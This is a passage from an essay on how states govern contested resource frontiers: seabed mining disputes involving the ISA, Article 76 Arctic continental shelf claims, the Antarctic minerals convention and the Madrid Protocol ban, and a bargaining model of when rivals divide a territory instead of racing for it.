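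No court is likely to settle the matter soon. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case against the United States without its consent. In July 2026, ISA members discussed whether to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside UNCLOS, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. An opinion would not bind the United States, though it could matter to banks and suppliers in member states.

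### Contractors, sponsors and buyers

The ISA has the most influence over companies that still want something from it. In July 2025 its Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025) took this as an oblique reference to The Metals Company. By March 2026 the ISA had singled out two contractors, NORI and TOML, and asked whether they had directly or indirectly helped to appropriate the Area's resources outside UNCLOS, or shared data from their contracts.

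When the two companies went to court, NORI asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry and keep the inquiry's findings from affecting NORI's contract extension. The chamber declined, but it ordered the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). NORI then received a five-year extension, while TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027. The ISA can still suspend or terminate a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations.

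NORI's defence may be that the American applicant is legally a different company. Greenpeace (2026) argues that the same few people run the parent and all its subsidiaries under one strategy. Antsygina notes that one judge, Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, left open whether this could be a misuse of separate legal personality. If the ISA cancelled NORI's contract, it could offer the site to someone else. Two companies might then hold rights to the same nodules from different authorities, which is the conflict the 1984 agreement was meant to avoid.

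The ISA has less leverage over Deep Sea Minerals. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore observes that the company has no ISA contract to lose and no sponsoring state that the ISA could hold to account. Nauru and Tonga, by contrast, have to show that they took reasonable care to supervise the companies they sponsor.

Article 139 of UNCLOS also requires other members to ensure that their citizens and companies, and any foreign companies those citizens or companies effectively control, follow the seabed rules. Canada could therefore be responsible for The Metals Company USA if its Canadian parent controls it. Members must make their best efforts, so a member that passes and enforces a suitable law has complied even if a company evades it. According to UiT, most members have not begun to pass such laws.

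The American applicants are vulnerable because they do not own the necessary technology. They have to show NOAA that they can obtain it, and most of the partners they name come from UNCLOS members. One applicant listed four suitable ships, which fly the flags of the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. The Metals Company depends on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor. If these governments forbade the work, the applicants would have to find other suppliers, which would take time and money but might not stop a well-funded company for long.

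Buyers face less certain risks. The Seabed Disputes Chamber said in 2011 that shipping minerals to land and processing them there are not "activities in the Area", so Article 139 probably does not cover a smelter. But Article 137 forbids members to recognise rights to minerals that a company acquired outside the treaty's rules, so a court in a member state might refuse to recognise a buyer's ownership of the metal. Refusing to buy worked fairly well against toothfish poachers, who needed the markets of CCAMLR's members. It would work less well here, because seabed miners could sell to the United States, whose government wants the metals.

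## Arctic seabed claims under Article 76 of the law of the sea

A company needs no permission from the International Seabed Authority to mine a coastal state's continental shelf, so the shelf's outer limit determines where the Authority's control over mining begins. UNCLOS lets a state extend its shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, but only on geological evidence and by a fixed procedure. Arctic states have used these rules to claim most of the Arctic Ocean floor.

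### The Truman Proclamation

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction over the oil and other minerals of the continental shelf off its coasts. He argued that the shelf was an extension of the land, that some deposits extended under the sea from the shore, and that nobody could extract the minerals without cooperation from the coast. The waters above remained high seas, and the United States would settle boundaries with its neighbours on equitable principles. The proclamation did not define the shelf's outer limit.

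Dunlap (2021), in *Truman proclamations*, describes a chain reaction of claims around the world. According to a list by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950), Mexico followed within about a month, Argentina in October 1946, and Chile and Peru in 1947. The seabed off Chile and Peru drops steeply close to shore, so both governments claimed the sea itself, out to 200 nautical miles.

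This rush wasted less than the race for Africa because the claimants mostly wanted different areas of seabed. Mexico's claim to the seabed off its own coast took nothing from the United States, and neither country had to build a post to defend its share. States with short coasts or none lost out because they had little or no shelf to claim.

The rush left open where the claims should stop, and the 1958 rule made that worse by letting a country's shelf extend as far as the country could drill. In 1969, in a case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice described the shelf as the natural prolongation of a country's land under the sea. That gave UNCLOS negotiators a basis for a limit that depended on geology and would not move whenever drilling improved.

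### How Article 76 sets the outer limit

Geologists use "continental shelf" for the shallow seabed next to the land. Beyond it, the seabed falls away down the continental slope and then levels off in a gentler rise. The shelf, slope and rise together make up the continental margin, and the legal shelf can include parts of all three. Under Article 76, which appears in the United Nations' *Continental Shelf*, a state works out its outer limit as follows:

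1. It gets 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its baseline, usually the low-water line, whatever the seabed is like.
2. If the margin extends further, the state finds the foot of the slope, normally the point at its base where the gradient changes most.
3. It measures outwards from the foot by either of two formulas. One allows 60 nautical miles. The other runs to the last point where the sedimentary rock is at least 1 percent as thick as the distance back to the foot. The state can use whichever reaches further.
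4. It checks the result against two limits, 350 nautical miles from the baseline and 100 nautical miles beyond the line where the sea is 2,500 metres deep. Again, it can use whichever is further out.
5. It joins the resulting points with straight lines of no more than 60 nautical miles.

On a hypothetical coast, the foot of the slope is 190 nautical miles out, the sea reaches a depth of 2,500 metres at 170, and the sediment beyond the foot is 2 kilometres thick everywhere. The first formula puts the edge of the shelf at 250 nautical miles. The second extends the shelf to where the sediment thickness is 1 percent of the distance from the foot, which here is 200 kilometres, or 108 nautical miles, so the edge is at 298. The two limits are 350 and 270, and the state can use the larger, so its shelf ends at 298. If the sediment were 4 kilometres thick, the second formula would put the edge at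 406, and the limit would cut the shelf back to 350.

Suppose a chain of underwater mountains runs out from the same coast, with the foot of its slope at 340 nautical miles and the 2,500-metre line at 320. The 60-mile formula then reaches 400 nautical miles, which is within the depth limit of 420. The type of feature the chain is determines how much of this seabed the state gets.

| Type of feature | Rule | Where the shelf ends |
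|---|---|---|
| **A submarine elevation that is a natural component of the margin, such as a plateau or bank** | Either limit may apply | 400 nautical miles |
| **A submarine ridge** | Only the 350-mile limit applies | 350 nautical miles |
| **An oceanic ridge on the deep ocean floor** | It is not part of the margin | 298 nautical miles, as without the chain |

Article 76 does not define these features or explain how to tell them apart. Claims to most of the disputed Arctic seabed depend on how these features are classified.

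### What the Commission decides

A party to UNCLOS must send its measurements to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of 21 scientists elected by the treaty's members. The Commission checks whether the evidence supports the proposed limits and makes recommendations. If the state sets its limits on the basis of those recommendations, they are "final and binding". If it disagrees with them, it must make a new or revised submission.

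Baumert (2024) explains in *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* that a coastal state has its shelf rights automatically, and that the Commission's review gives other states confidence in exactly where the shelf ends. The Commission does not grant those rights or draw boundaries between neighbours. Article 83 leaves the boundaries to the countries themselves or, if they cannot agree, to the treaty's procedures for settling disputes.

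Under its own rules, the Commission will not examine an area under a land or maritime dispute unless every party to the dispute consents. It is therefore unlikely to review the seabed around the Falkland Islands, which Britain and Argentina both claim. A neighbour with a competing claim can block a review, but it cannot cancel the other state's underlying right.

The procedure is also slow. The United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS* listed 98 original submissions by the end of August 2026, and the Commission had made recommendations on 35 of them. Baumert expected a new submission to wait several decades. In 2009, states rushed to file 21 submissions between 4 and 12 May because a ten-year deadline for many countries expired on the 13th. Filing early gave a state an earlier review, but it did not take any seabed from states that filed later.

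### What a state pays for the outer shelf

Article 82 requires the coastal state to make payments for minerals taken beyond 200 nautical miles through the ISA, which distributes them among UNCLOS members. *Article 76 of the LOSC* links this duty closely to the negotiations over how far the shelf could extend.

Suppose an oil field beyond 200 nautical miles produces $1 billion of oil a year for twenty years. The state pays nothing for the first five years. It pays 1 percent, or $10 million, in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7 percent, or $70 million, in the twelfth. Over twenty years it pays $840 million, which is 4.2 percent of the value of the oil. The charge applies to production, not profit, so if costs use up 80 percent of the revenue, a 7 percent charge equals 35 percent of the profit.

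Under Article 82, a developing country that is a net importer of the mineral pays nothing. The United States probably has no legal duty to pay either. Baumert thinks the article is hard to regard as customary law because states have rarely applied it.

### Russia, Denmark and Canada on the Lomonosov Ridge

The Lomonosov Ridge is an underwater mountain chain about 1,800 kilometres long. It runs from the seabed off Siberia, past the North Pole, to the seabed off Greenland and Canada's Ellesmere Island.

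In December 2001 Russia made the first submission to the Commission, and it included much of the ridge. The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (2023) reports that it replied in June 2002 that Russia's materials did not show the ridge to be a submarine elevation. It reached the same conclusion about the neighbouring Alpha-Mendeleev complex, "according to the current state of scientific knowledge", and asked for a revised submission. Russian expeditions then sought better evidence.

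In August 2007, two Russian submersibles reached the seabed at the North Pole, more than four kilometres down, and planted a titanium flag. Canada's foreign minister objected that this was not the fifteenth century. The flag had no legal effect, because rights to the continental shelf do not depend on occupation, but soundings and rock samples could help Russia's case.

In May 2008 ministers from Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States met in Ilulissat, Greenland. Their Ilulissat Declaration stated that the law of the sea already governed the Arctic Ocean, that they would settle overlapping claims in an orderly way, and that they saw no need for a new comprehensive treaty. The declaration was a political commitment, not a binding agreement. It suited the five countries because a treaty on the Antarctic model might have frozen their claims and given other countries a vote. Iceland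 objected to not being invited.

In December 2014 Denmark made a submission for roughly 900,000 square kilometres of seabed north of Greenland, reaching Russia's 200-mile zone. Russia filed a revised submission in August 2015, arguing that the Lomonosov Ridge and several neighbouring features had continental origins, according to Arctic.ru's *Russia re-applies for Arctic shelf expansion* (2015). Canada made its Arctic submission in May 2019. In March 2021 Russia extended its proposed limits to the 200-mile zones of Greenland and Canada, which increased the overlap with Denmark's submission to about 800,000 square kilometres. Canada enlarged its submission in December 2022.

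The three countries can all be right about the geology, because the ridge may be continuous with the land at both ends. The Commission could accept all three submissions and leave the governments to divide the ridge. All three would lose if the Commission classified it as an oceanic ridge, because it would then extend nobody's shelf and much of the seabed would go to the Area.

That common interest may help explain why no neighbour blocked the review of Russia's submission. On 27 March 2014, nine days after Russia annexed Crimea, Denmark and Russia reached an agreement under which Denmark later declined to object. Canada and the United States did not object either, provided that the recommendations left their own limits and boundaries open. The scientists reviewing the submission met the Russian delegation 34 times, including after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In February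 2023 the Commission endorsed most of what Russia had asked for, about 1.7 million square kilometres, according to Arctic.ru's *UN CLCS approves Russia's Arctic seabed submission* (2023).

### The American limits and the position in 2026

In December 2023 the United States announced the outer limits of its continental shelf, which include about a million square kilometres of seabed beyond 200 nautical miles, more than half of it in the Arctic. Because it has not joined UNCLOS, it published the coordinates on a government website and made no submission to the Commission. It says that the formulas and limits in Article 76 are customary law and that it followed them.

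Critics accuse the United States of picking the parts of UNCLOS it likes. Baumert, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, replies that it also accepted the parts that reduce its shelf. He points out that it ended its Arctic shelf at the Chukchi Borderland, a plateau north of Alaska, although the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf had accepted that this plateau connects to a ridge reaching towards Canada. The limits look moderate, but other governments have only the American data and maps to judge them by, and most lack the experts to check them. The United States says it is open to making a submission as a non-member, but the Commission has not decided whether it would review one.

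| State | Submission | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | 2006 | The Commission made its recommendations in 2009 |
| **Russia** | 2001, with several revisions since 2015 | Mostly endorsed; the part around the Gakkel Ridge is still under review |
| **Denmark, for northern Greenland** | 2014 | Waiting for the Commission to appoint a panel |
| **Canada** | 2019 | Not yet presented to the Commission |
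| **United States** | None | Limits announced in 2023; Russia rejects them |

Russia repeated its rejection of the American continental shelf limits at the ISA's assembly in July 2026. Xinhua's *Russia rejects U.S. unilateral expansion of continental shelf boundaries* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation also called any unilateral American development of the claimed seabed unacceptable. The objection seems mainly procedural, because the limits stay on the American side of the boundary the two countries agreed on in 1990.

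The disagreement could soon matter in practice. The US government has created a "High Arctic" planning area of 109 million acres, according to Petroleum News, and its draft oil and gas plan of November 2025 includes a lease sale there, beyond 200 nautical miles (Saving Seafood, 2025). The plan was the first of three drafts, and the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* says that including an area does not guarantee a sale.

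### Is this a legal land grab?

Every square kilometre that a state adds to its shelf comes out of the Area. According to Baumert, seabed within 200 nautical miles of a coast makes up about 35 percent of the world's seafloor, and extended shelves add about 9 percent. If the shelf had stopped at 200 nautical miles, as some states wanted during the UNCLOS negotiations, the Area would have covered about 65 percent of the seafloor instead of 56, so extended shelves have reduced it by about a seventh.

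The share is much larger in the central Arctic, where Russia's 2021 limits alone took in about 70 percent of the seabed beyond the coastal states' 200-mile zones. The ISA also has no role in the Commission's review, so nobody there argues for the common heritage. Neighbouring states are most likely to study a submission closely, but in the Arctic they want the Commission to accept the same ridges as part of their own continental shelves.

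Article 76 protected the international seabed (the Area) better than the 1958 rule did, because the earlier rule set no fixed outer limit on continental shelf claims. Whether Article 76 counts as a land grab depends on whether the alternative was a strict 200-mile limit or continued expansion. Continued expansion seems more likely, since states with wide continental margins had already claimed them and were unlikely to sign a treaty that took them away. But Article 82 gave other states only modest payments in return, and none for an oil field's first five years of production.

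### Why the Arctic states comply

The rules give the Arctic states most of what they want. The US Geological Survey estimates that the Arctic holds 13 percent of the world's undiscovered oil and 30 percent of its undiscovered gas (cited in The Moscow Times, 2021). Most of this oil and gas probably lies in fairly shallow water near the coasts, within the 200-mile zones. The extended shelf is mostly deeper and icier, and nobody knows what it is worth.

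Suppose a state holds seabed worth 90 under the rules and could gain another 10 by breaking them. Other states might respond by refusing to recognise its limits, which would keep oil companies away and leave it with nothing. Breaking the rules would be worthwhile only if the chance of this were below one in ten. A state with little to lose under the rules would take the risk more readily. The United States had less to lose under the seabed mining regime than under Article 76, which may be why it follows Article 76 but rejects the ISA's authority over mining.

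Neighbours have also divided overlapping claims when they wanted to. Norway and Russia settled a forty-year dispute in the Barents Sea in 2010 by splitting the contested area roughly in half, and Canada, Denmark and Greenland agreed on land and sea boundaries in 2022 (Fietta, *Canada, Denmark and Greenland agree land and maritime boundaries in the Arctic*, 2022). The Lomonosov Ridge will be harder because three countries have to agree, and Russia and Canada have both opted out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries. The three have little reason to settle soon, since Denmark's and Canada's submissions are still in the queue and no company is trying to drill there. A large, profitable deposit in the overlap would make waiting much harder than the flag did.

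## Uncertainty over who will benefit

Governments can sometimes agree on rules for a frontier because none of them can tell who would gain from the rules. In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this situation the veil of uncertainty. A party that cannot predict how a rule will affect it has reason to accept a fair one, in case it later needs the rule's protection.

Rules create more of this uncertainty than single decisions do. A government whose company has just found an oil field will oppose sharing that field. But it may accept a rule for sharing every field found over the next fifty years, because it does not know how many its own companies will find. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to predict whether they will gain.

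### Real uncertainty and imagined ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls had already described a "veil of ignorance" in 1971, when he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they knew nothing about their own place in society. Real people do know their place, so this thought experiment requires them to set that knowledge aside. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people actually don't know how a rule will affect them. Econlib, an economics website, gives Buchanan's standard example, the rules on who pays for accidents. People know a lot about themselves but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them might agree on a rule beforehand.

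A diplomat knows which country she represents. The political scientist Oran Young remarked in *International Regimes* (1980) that actors in real situations would "virtually never" operate behind Rawls's veil. His *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) asked why states manage to set up shared rules for some natural resources and fail with others that look similar. He answered with a model he called institutional bargaining, citing Brennan and Buchanan. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, summarise it as a search for terms that everyone can accept when nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes. The parties then have reason to look for arrangements that benefit all of them, as well as to argue over shares. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes Rawls's veil from the veil of uncertainty, which comes from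 whatever makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time.

Not every kind of uncertainty has this effect. In the seabed negotiations, price forecasts were unreliable, but everyone could see which few countries had the technology to mine. Those countries did not know how much they would gain, but they knew they were more likely to gain than the others, and they bargained accordingly.

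### A race with one winner

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can either race for a territory, with the winner taking all of it, or sign a treaty that divides it. Each values a share at its square root, so the whole territory is worth 1 and a quarter of it is worth 0.5. Each additional part is then worth less than the one before, as it would be for a country that needs some nickel but has little use for ten times as much. Such a country would rather split the territory equally than race for it at even odds, because half for certain is worth about 0.71 to it, while an even chance of getting everything is worth only 0.5.

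If a side expects to win with probability *p*, the race is worth *p* to it. A guaranteed share *s* is worth √*s*, so the side should accept any share of at least *p*². A deal is possible if the two sides' minimum shares add up to no more than the whole territory.

| What the two sides expect | A needs | B needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each has an even chance** | 25% | 25% | 50% |
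| **A has a 90% chance, B has 10%** | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| **A is certain to win** | 100% | 0% | Nothing |
| **Each thinks its own chance is 80%** | 64% | 64% | The demands exceed the total by 28% |

When the sides agree about the odds, the share left to bargain over is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is largest when the odds are even and shrinks towards zero as one side becomes certain to win. If A had a 99 percent chance of winning, it would insist on 98 percent of the territory, leaving only about 2 percent to bargain over.

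A lead alone therefore doesn't prevent agreement. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning and B has a 10 percent chance, both sides do better with a treaty that gives A 85 percent and B 15 percent. A gets a value of 0.92 instead of 0.90, and B gets 0.39 instead of 0.10. But a lead makes an equal division unlikely. A side accepts half only if it thinks its chance of winning is no more than about 71 percent, because 0.71 squared is roughly 0.5. So in this model, the veil is necessary only for a treaty on equal terms.

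Mutual overconfidence is more damaging than one side having a lead. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, at least one must be wrong, yet neither will accept what the other offers. Sharing information about their ships or drilling equipment could bring their estimates closer together. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its own chances, because it gets better terms if the other overestimates them.

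The result also depends on the assumption that value grows with the square root of the share. If value is instead proportional to the share, a side with a 90 percent chance demands 90 percent and its rival demands 10, so neither gains from a treaty, and any overconfidence on either side rules one out. A mining company that can sell all its ore at a steady price may value its share this way, since twice as much ore is worth about twice as much to it.

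Certainty, mutual overconfidence and proportional (or linear) preferences can therefore each block agreement. But the model assumes that racing wastes nothing. If the race destroyed a fifth of the territory's value, a side with linear preferences and a 90 percent chance of winning would accept 72 percent of the territory, and its rival would accept 8 percent. They could divide the remaining 20 percent, which the race would have destroyed. Agreement is hardest when a race would waste little and the leader is sure of winning, and the same calculation applies to a race to develop AI. The model also assumes that both sides keep the agreement, but a leader that grows stronger may break it.

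### Antarctic minerals before anyone had found them

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 does not mention mining. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention* explains that mining rules were not urgent and that the negotiators understood how hard it would be to reach a more comprehensive agreement. Article IV froze the claims to territory, but Westermeyer (1983) pointed out in *Alternative Regimes for Future Mineral Resource Development in Antarctica* that the treaty did not settle who could have the resources.

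This became a problem once companies took an interest. By 1969 at least three had asked governments about prospecting. A claimant could have issued a permit under its own mining law, but governments that rejected its claim would have rejected the permit too. If a government without a claim had issued a permit for the same place, the claimant would have objected. In 1975 Texas Geophysical Instruments applied to the US State Department for a permit to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas, but the department did not issue one.

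Very little was known about Antarctica's mineral resources. Rock is exposed on only about 2 percent of the continent, and geologists had barely examined that. In the early 1970s a research ship, the *Glomar Challenger*, found traces of natural gas offshore, though these probably had no bearing on whether there was oil. Around the same time, newspapers reported the US Geological Survey's rough estimate of Antarctic oil and gas. The estimate was based on almost no data, and experts later discredited it, but the price of oil had just risen sharply and the figure encouraged speculation.

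In 1976 the consultative parties, the states with a vote under the treaty, informally agreed to hold off on mineral exploration and mining. The next year they formally urged voluntary restraint while they worked towards a solution. They dealt with fishing first, partly because ships were already catching krill and partly because they expected fishing rules to be easier to negotiate. In July 1981 they decided to negotiate a minerals agreement "as a matter of urgency".

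According to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica*, the governments thought they were much more likely to agree before anyone made a major discovery. They feared that if a company found a large deposit first, it would start extracting it under its own country's law or a claimant's. This is close to what the theory predicts, and it is useful evidence because the governments reached the conclusion for practical reasons.

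It is not a clean test, however, because the parties had other reasons to act. Malaysia was calling for a new international agreement on Antarctica, and the UN General Assembly took up the question in 1983. The consultative parties wanted to show that they could manage the continent themselves, preferably before the treaty became open to review in 1991. They were also only partly uncertain about who would benefit. Each claimant knew which sector it claimed, and everyone knew which countries had offshore drilling companies, but no one knew whether any sector contained oil worth extracting.

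### The 1988 minerals convention

The parties adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington in June 1988. It would have allowed companies to prospect after giving notice through a sponsoring state. Further exploration or mining would have required a commission to open the area by consensus.

A committee of ten states would then have regulated the area. Four would have been claimants, including any state that claimed that area, and the other six, including the United States and the Soviet Union, would have been states without claims. To approve a company's plan, the committee would have needed a two-thirds majority overall and a simple majority within each group. If all ten voted, at least three claimants and four of the others would have had to agree, so two claimants or three of the others could have blocked a plan.

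The convention gave no state a fixed share of the minerals or the income, which was a sensible way to bargain under uncertainty. A claimant that didn't know whether its sector contained oil could not say what percentage it needed, but it knew it would need a strong voice in decisions if somebody found some.

The convention never came into force. To do so, it needed ratification by sixteen of the twenty consultative parties that negotiated it, including every state needed to set up the committees for the whole continent. In practice this gave each claimant a veto. In May 1989 Australia announced that it would not sign, and France soon took the same position. Both wanted a ban on mining instead.

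Environmental groups had long argued that even strict rules would encourage mining, because companies are more willing to invest when they know their legal position. Two accidents in early 1989 strengthened the opposition. In January an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled a much larger amount of crude oil in Alaska.

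The convention's failure does not contradict the theory. The convention ended because of a dispute over whether anyone should mine at all, not because someone had discovered a large deposit and decided they could do better without a treaty. Uncertainty about who will gain may help governments agree on how to manage a resource, but it does not settle whether to use it.

### The mining ban and what happens in 2048

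In October 1991 the parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty in Madrid. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Two years earlier, according to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica*, few consultative parties had been willing to consider banning mining altogether.

The ban has no expiry date. The year 2048 matters because the Protocol entered into force in January 1998 and the procedure for changing it becomes somewhat easier after fifty years. Until then, the parties can lift the ban only if every consultative party agrees. From January 2048 any consultative party can call a conference to review the Protocol. A proposal to lift the ban must then pass several tests:

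- A majority of all the Protocol's parties must adopt it, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 of those from 1991.
- It must include a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Those rules must also protect every state's position on territorial claims.

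Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto after 2048. States that gained a vote after those 26 lose their individual vetoes, a fairly small change. If nobody calls a conference, the ban continues.

Any party may withdraw from the Protocol if a conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not entered into force within three years. Withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. The earliest a state could leave this way is about 2053, and at least 20 of the 26 would have to have supported the change first. A withdrawing state would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, so it could not make a new territorial claim.

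The two-rival model does not explain the ban very well. It predicts that each side will demand a share at least as good as its chance in the race, but the ban gives everyone nothing. The simplest explanation is that the parties expected little from mining and thought quarrelling over it would be damaging. Suppose a government thinks there is one chance in fifty that Antarctic oil will ever be worth extracting, and that its own share would then be worth 100. Keeping mining legal is worth 2 to it on average. It should accept a ban if it would lose more than 2 from disputes over mining, whether because they damaged the treaty or angered voters at home. If it knew the oil was worth extracting, accepting the ban would mean giving up 100.

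The Protocol also helps preserve the uncertainty that made it acceptable. Because it bans commercial prospecting, companies cannot legally look for a deposit that might turn their governments against the ban. Scientific surveys may still reveal one, which is partly why other governments worry about Russian seismic work in the Weddell Sea. Nobody has yet found Antarctic minerals that a company could extract at a profit, so the ban is as untested as the seabed rules were for decades.

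### When uncertainty delays agreement

Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may fail to agree on its terms. When the rivals in the model have even chances, both would accept any division between 25–75 and 75–25, but each would prefer to get the 75. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the prospect of a long-lasting agreement makes this problem worse, because states that expect to live with the terms for decades have more to gain from holding out for better ones.

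Fearon's main example is the early Cold War arms race. In June 1955 Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was willing to pay for a longer arms race because he expected the Soviets to back down first. If the Soviets also expected to outlast the Americans, the two governments closely resembled the overconfident rivals in the model.

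This seems to contradict Brennan and Buchanan, who thought that permanent rules were easier to agree on. I think the two arguments apply to different situations. If a government already knows which terms would suit it, as each side does in a border dispute, permanence raises the stakes and gives it a reason to hold out. But permanence also makes it harder to predict which terms would suit a government that doesn't already know. The Antarctic negotiators were in both situations at once, since claimants knew they wanted a strong voice for claimants but didn't know whether their own sectors had any oil.

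Evidence from fishing gives less support to the idea that uncertainty about who will benefit makes agreement easier. After coastal states gained control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, they had to decide how to divide the catch among their own fleets. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* (2002) examines Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada, and argues that the high uncertainty of the early years made disputes over shares worse. But it acknowledges that uncertainty may work differently when people are founding a political order than when they are dividing up an industry with established factions. Antarctica falls in between, because seven states already had claims but there was no mining industry to protect.

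Economic models of environmental treaties also give mixed results. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measured how hard it was to reach agreement by the payments needed to leave every country better off, and found that uncertainty made agreement easier. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, credit Na and Shin with showing in 1998 that the veil of uncertainty could help such agreements succeed. However, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, observe that uncertainty often gives governments an excuse to do nothing, and regard the cases in which ignorance helps as exceptions.

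Governments took nineteen years to reach a lasting agreement on Antarctic minerals, from 1972, when they first put the subject on the agenda of an official meeting, to 1991, when they signed the mining ban. Levy and colleagues note that international agreements of this kind often take two decades or more. The delay did little damage in Antarctica because no company was ready to drill and governments were refusing permits in the meantime. It would have mattered much more if anyone had been able to start mining within a year or two.

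A state may also be reluctant to give up a right because it does not know what the right is worth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a resource will be worth 100 to it, and otherwise nothing. It would lose 10 on average under a permanent ban, so it will refuse if it values the ban's benefits at only 6. If the ban has a review clause, and the government expects to recover half the resource's value through a later agreement, its expected loss falls to 5 and it should accept.

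The Madrid negotiations followed roughly this pattern. In June 1991 the United States held up the text because it thought the ban would be too hard to lift. It agreed to sign after the other governments accepted the withdrawal clause. Such a clause makes a ban easier to accept but less secure, so governments that want permanent protection have reason to make withdrawal slow and difficult.

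## Which conditions let states forestall a race

Governments made rules for Antarctica, the Moon, the deep seabed and the Arctic shelf before anyone had seized much of them, but failed to do so for Africa. Eight conditions might explain the difference. A condition can explain it only if it could have been absent, so each definition below includes what would count as its absence.

| Condition | It is absent if, when governments negotiate, |
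|---|---|
| **Uncertain winners** | they can tell who would gain most from a race |
| **Low value** | someone expects to earn more there within ten years than it costs to take and hold the place |
| **Capable parties inside** | more than about a dozen states could take a large share within ten years, or one that could stays outside |
| **Access preferred** | the strongest state would rather own territory or resources than share the use of them |
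| **Claims spared** | a state has to give up a claim it has already made |
| **Checkable compliance** | a state could break the main rules for years without others being able to prove it |
| **No ready industry** | a company or state agency has the equipment to break the rules and would profit by it |
| **Enough time** | someone could take a large share before the talks are likely to finish |

The scores below reflect conditions when governments settled each agreement. For the Area, that is 1994, when most industrial states accepted the seabed rules. For Africa, it is the time of the Berlin conference, which regulated claims without limiting them.

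| | Africa, 1884–85 | Antarctica, 1959 | The Area, 1994 | Arctic shelf, 1982 | Moon, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain winners** | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| **Low value** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Capable parties inside** | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| **Access preferred** | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Claims spared** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
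| **Checkable compliance** | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **No ready industry** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Enough time** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The African scores are the most debatable. Britain and France were likely to gain most, but few people foresaw that a Belgian king would get the Congo. Many British politicians thought colonies were a waste of money, which might justify a "yes" for low value. But conquest had become cheap, and Leopold and the trading companies expected to profit. The Berlin conference excluded African governments, which was unjust, but it included nearly every power able to take a large part of the continent. Britain cared more about access to the Congo than about owning it, but it was making treaties to secure the Niger delta for itself.

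Each claimant in Antarctica knew which sector it wanted but not whether the sector was worth anything. The Area gets a "yes" for low value only because of the date, since many people in the 1970s expected mining to become profitable soon. The United States disclaimed ownership of the deep seabed but wanted its companies to keep the nodules they collected, which would leave fewer for everyone else. States can easily see mining ships but have difficulty determining a mining company's profits and real owners.

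In 1982 the Arctic states did not know which underwater ridges would count as continental shelf, but they knew that coastal states would gain and landlocked states would not. The Arctic case is rated "partly" for capable parties because the United States never joined UNCLOS but follows Article 76.

In 1967, neither superpower could be sure of landing on the Moon first, and no government had a territorial claim there. Moltz notes that Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens lunar stations to other parties on a reciprocal basis, but inspectors would need a spacecraft to reach them.

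### What five cases can show

A condition is not necessary if governments reached an agreement without it. The agreements on the Area and the Arctic shelf show that the winners of a race do not have to be uncertain. The Area also shows that not every capable party has to join, and the Arctic shelf shows that the leading power does not have to prefer access. Sparing existing claims was not enough by itself, because the Berlin powers did that too and still failed to forestall a race.

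Low value, the lack of a ready industry and enough time to negotiate each match the outcome in every case. But the three conditions overlap heavily, since a place that cannot yet earn money attracts no industry, and the absence of industry leaves time to negotiate. The time condition is also nearly true by definition, because states can only forestall a race before it is over. It is still useful for forecasting, because forecasters can estimate separately how long talks will take and how soon somebody could take a large share.

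A perfect fit is weak evidence when there are so few cases. Suppose all eight conditions were irrelevant and each had an 80 percent chance of being present in any given case. Each condition would still have about an 8 percent chance of being present in all four successes and absent in Africa. If the conditions were independent, the chance that at least one of the eight would fit this pattern would be about 50 percent.

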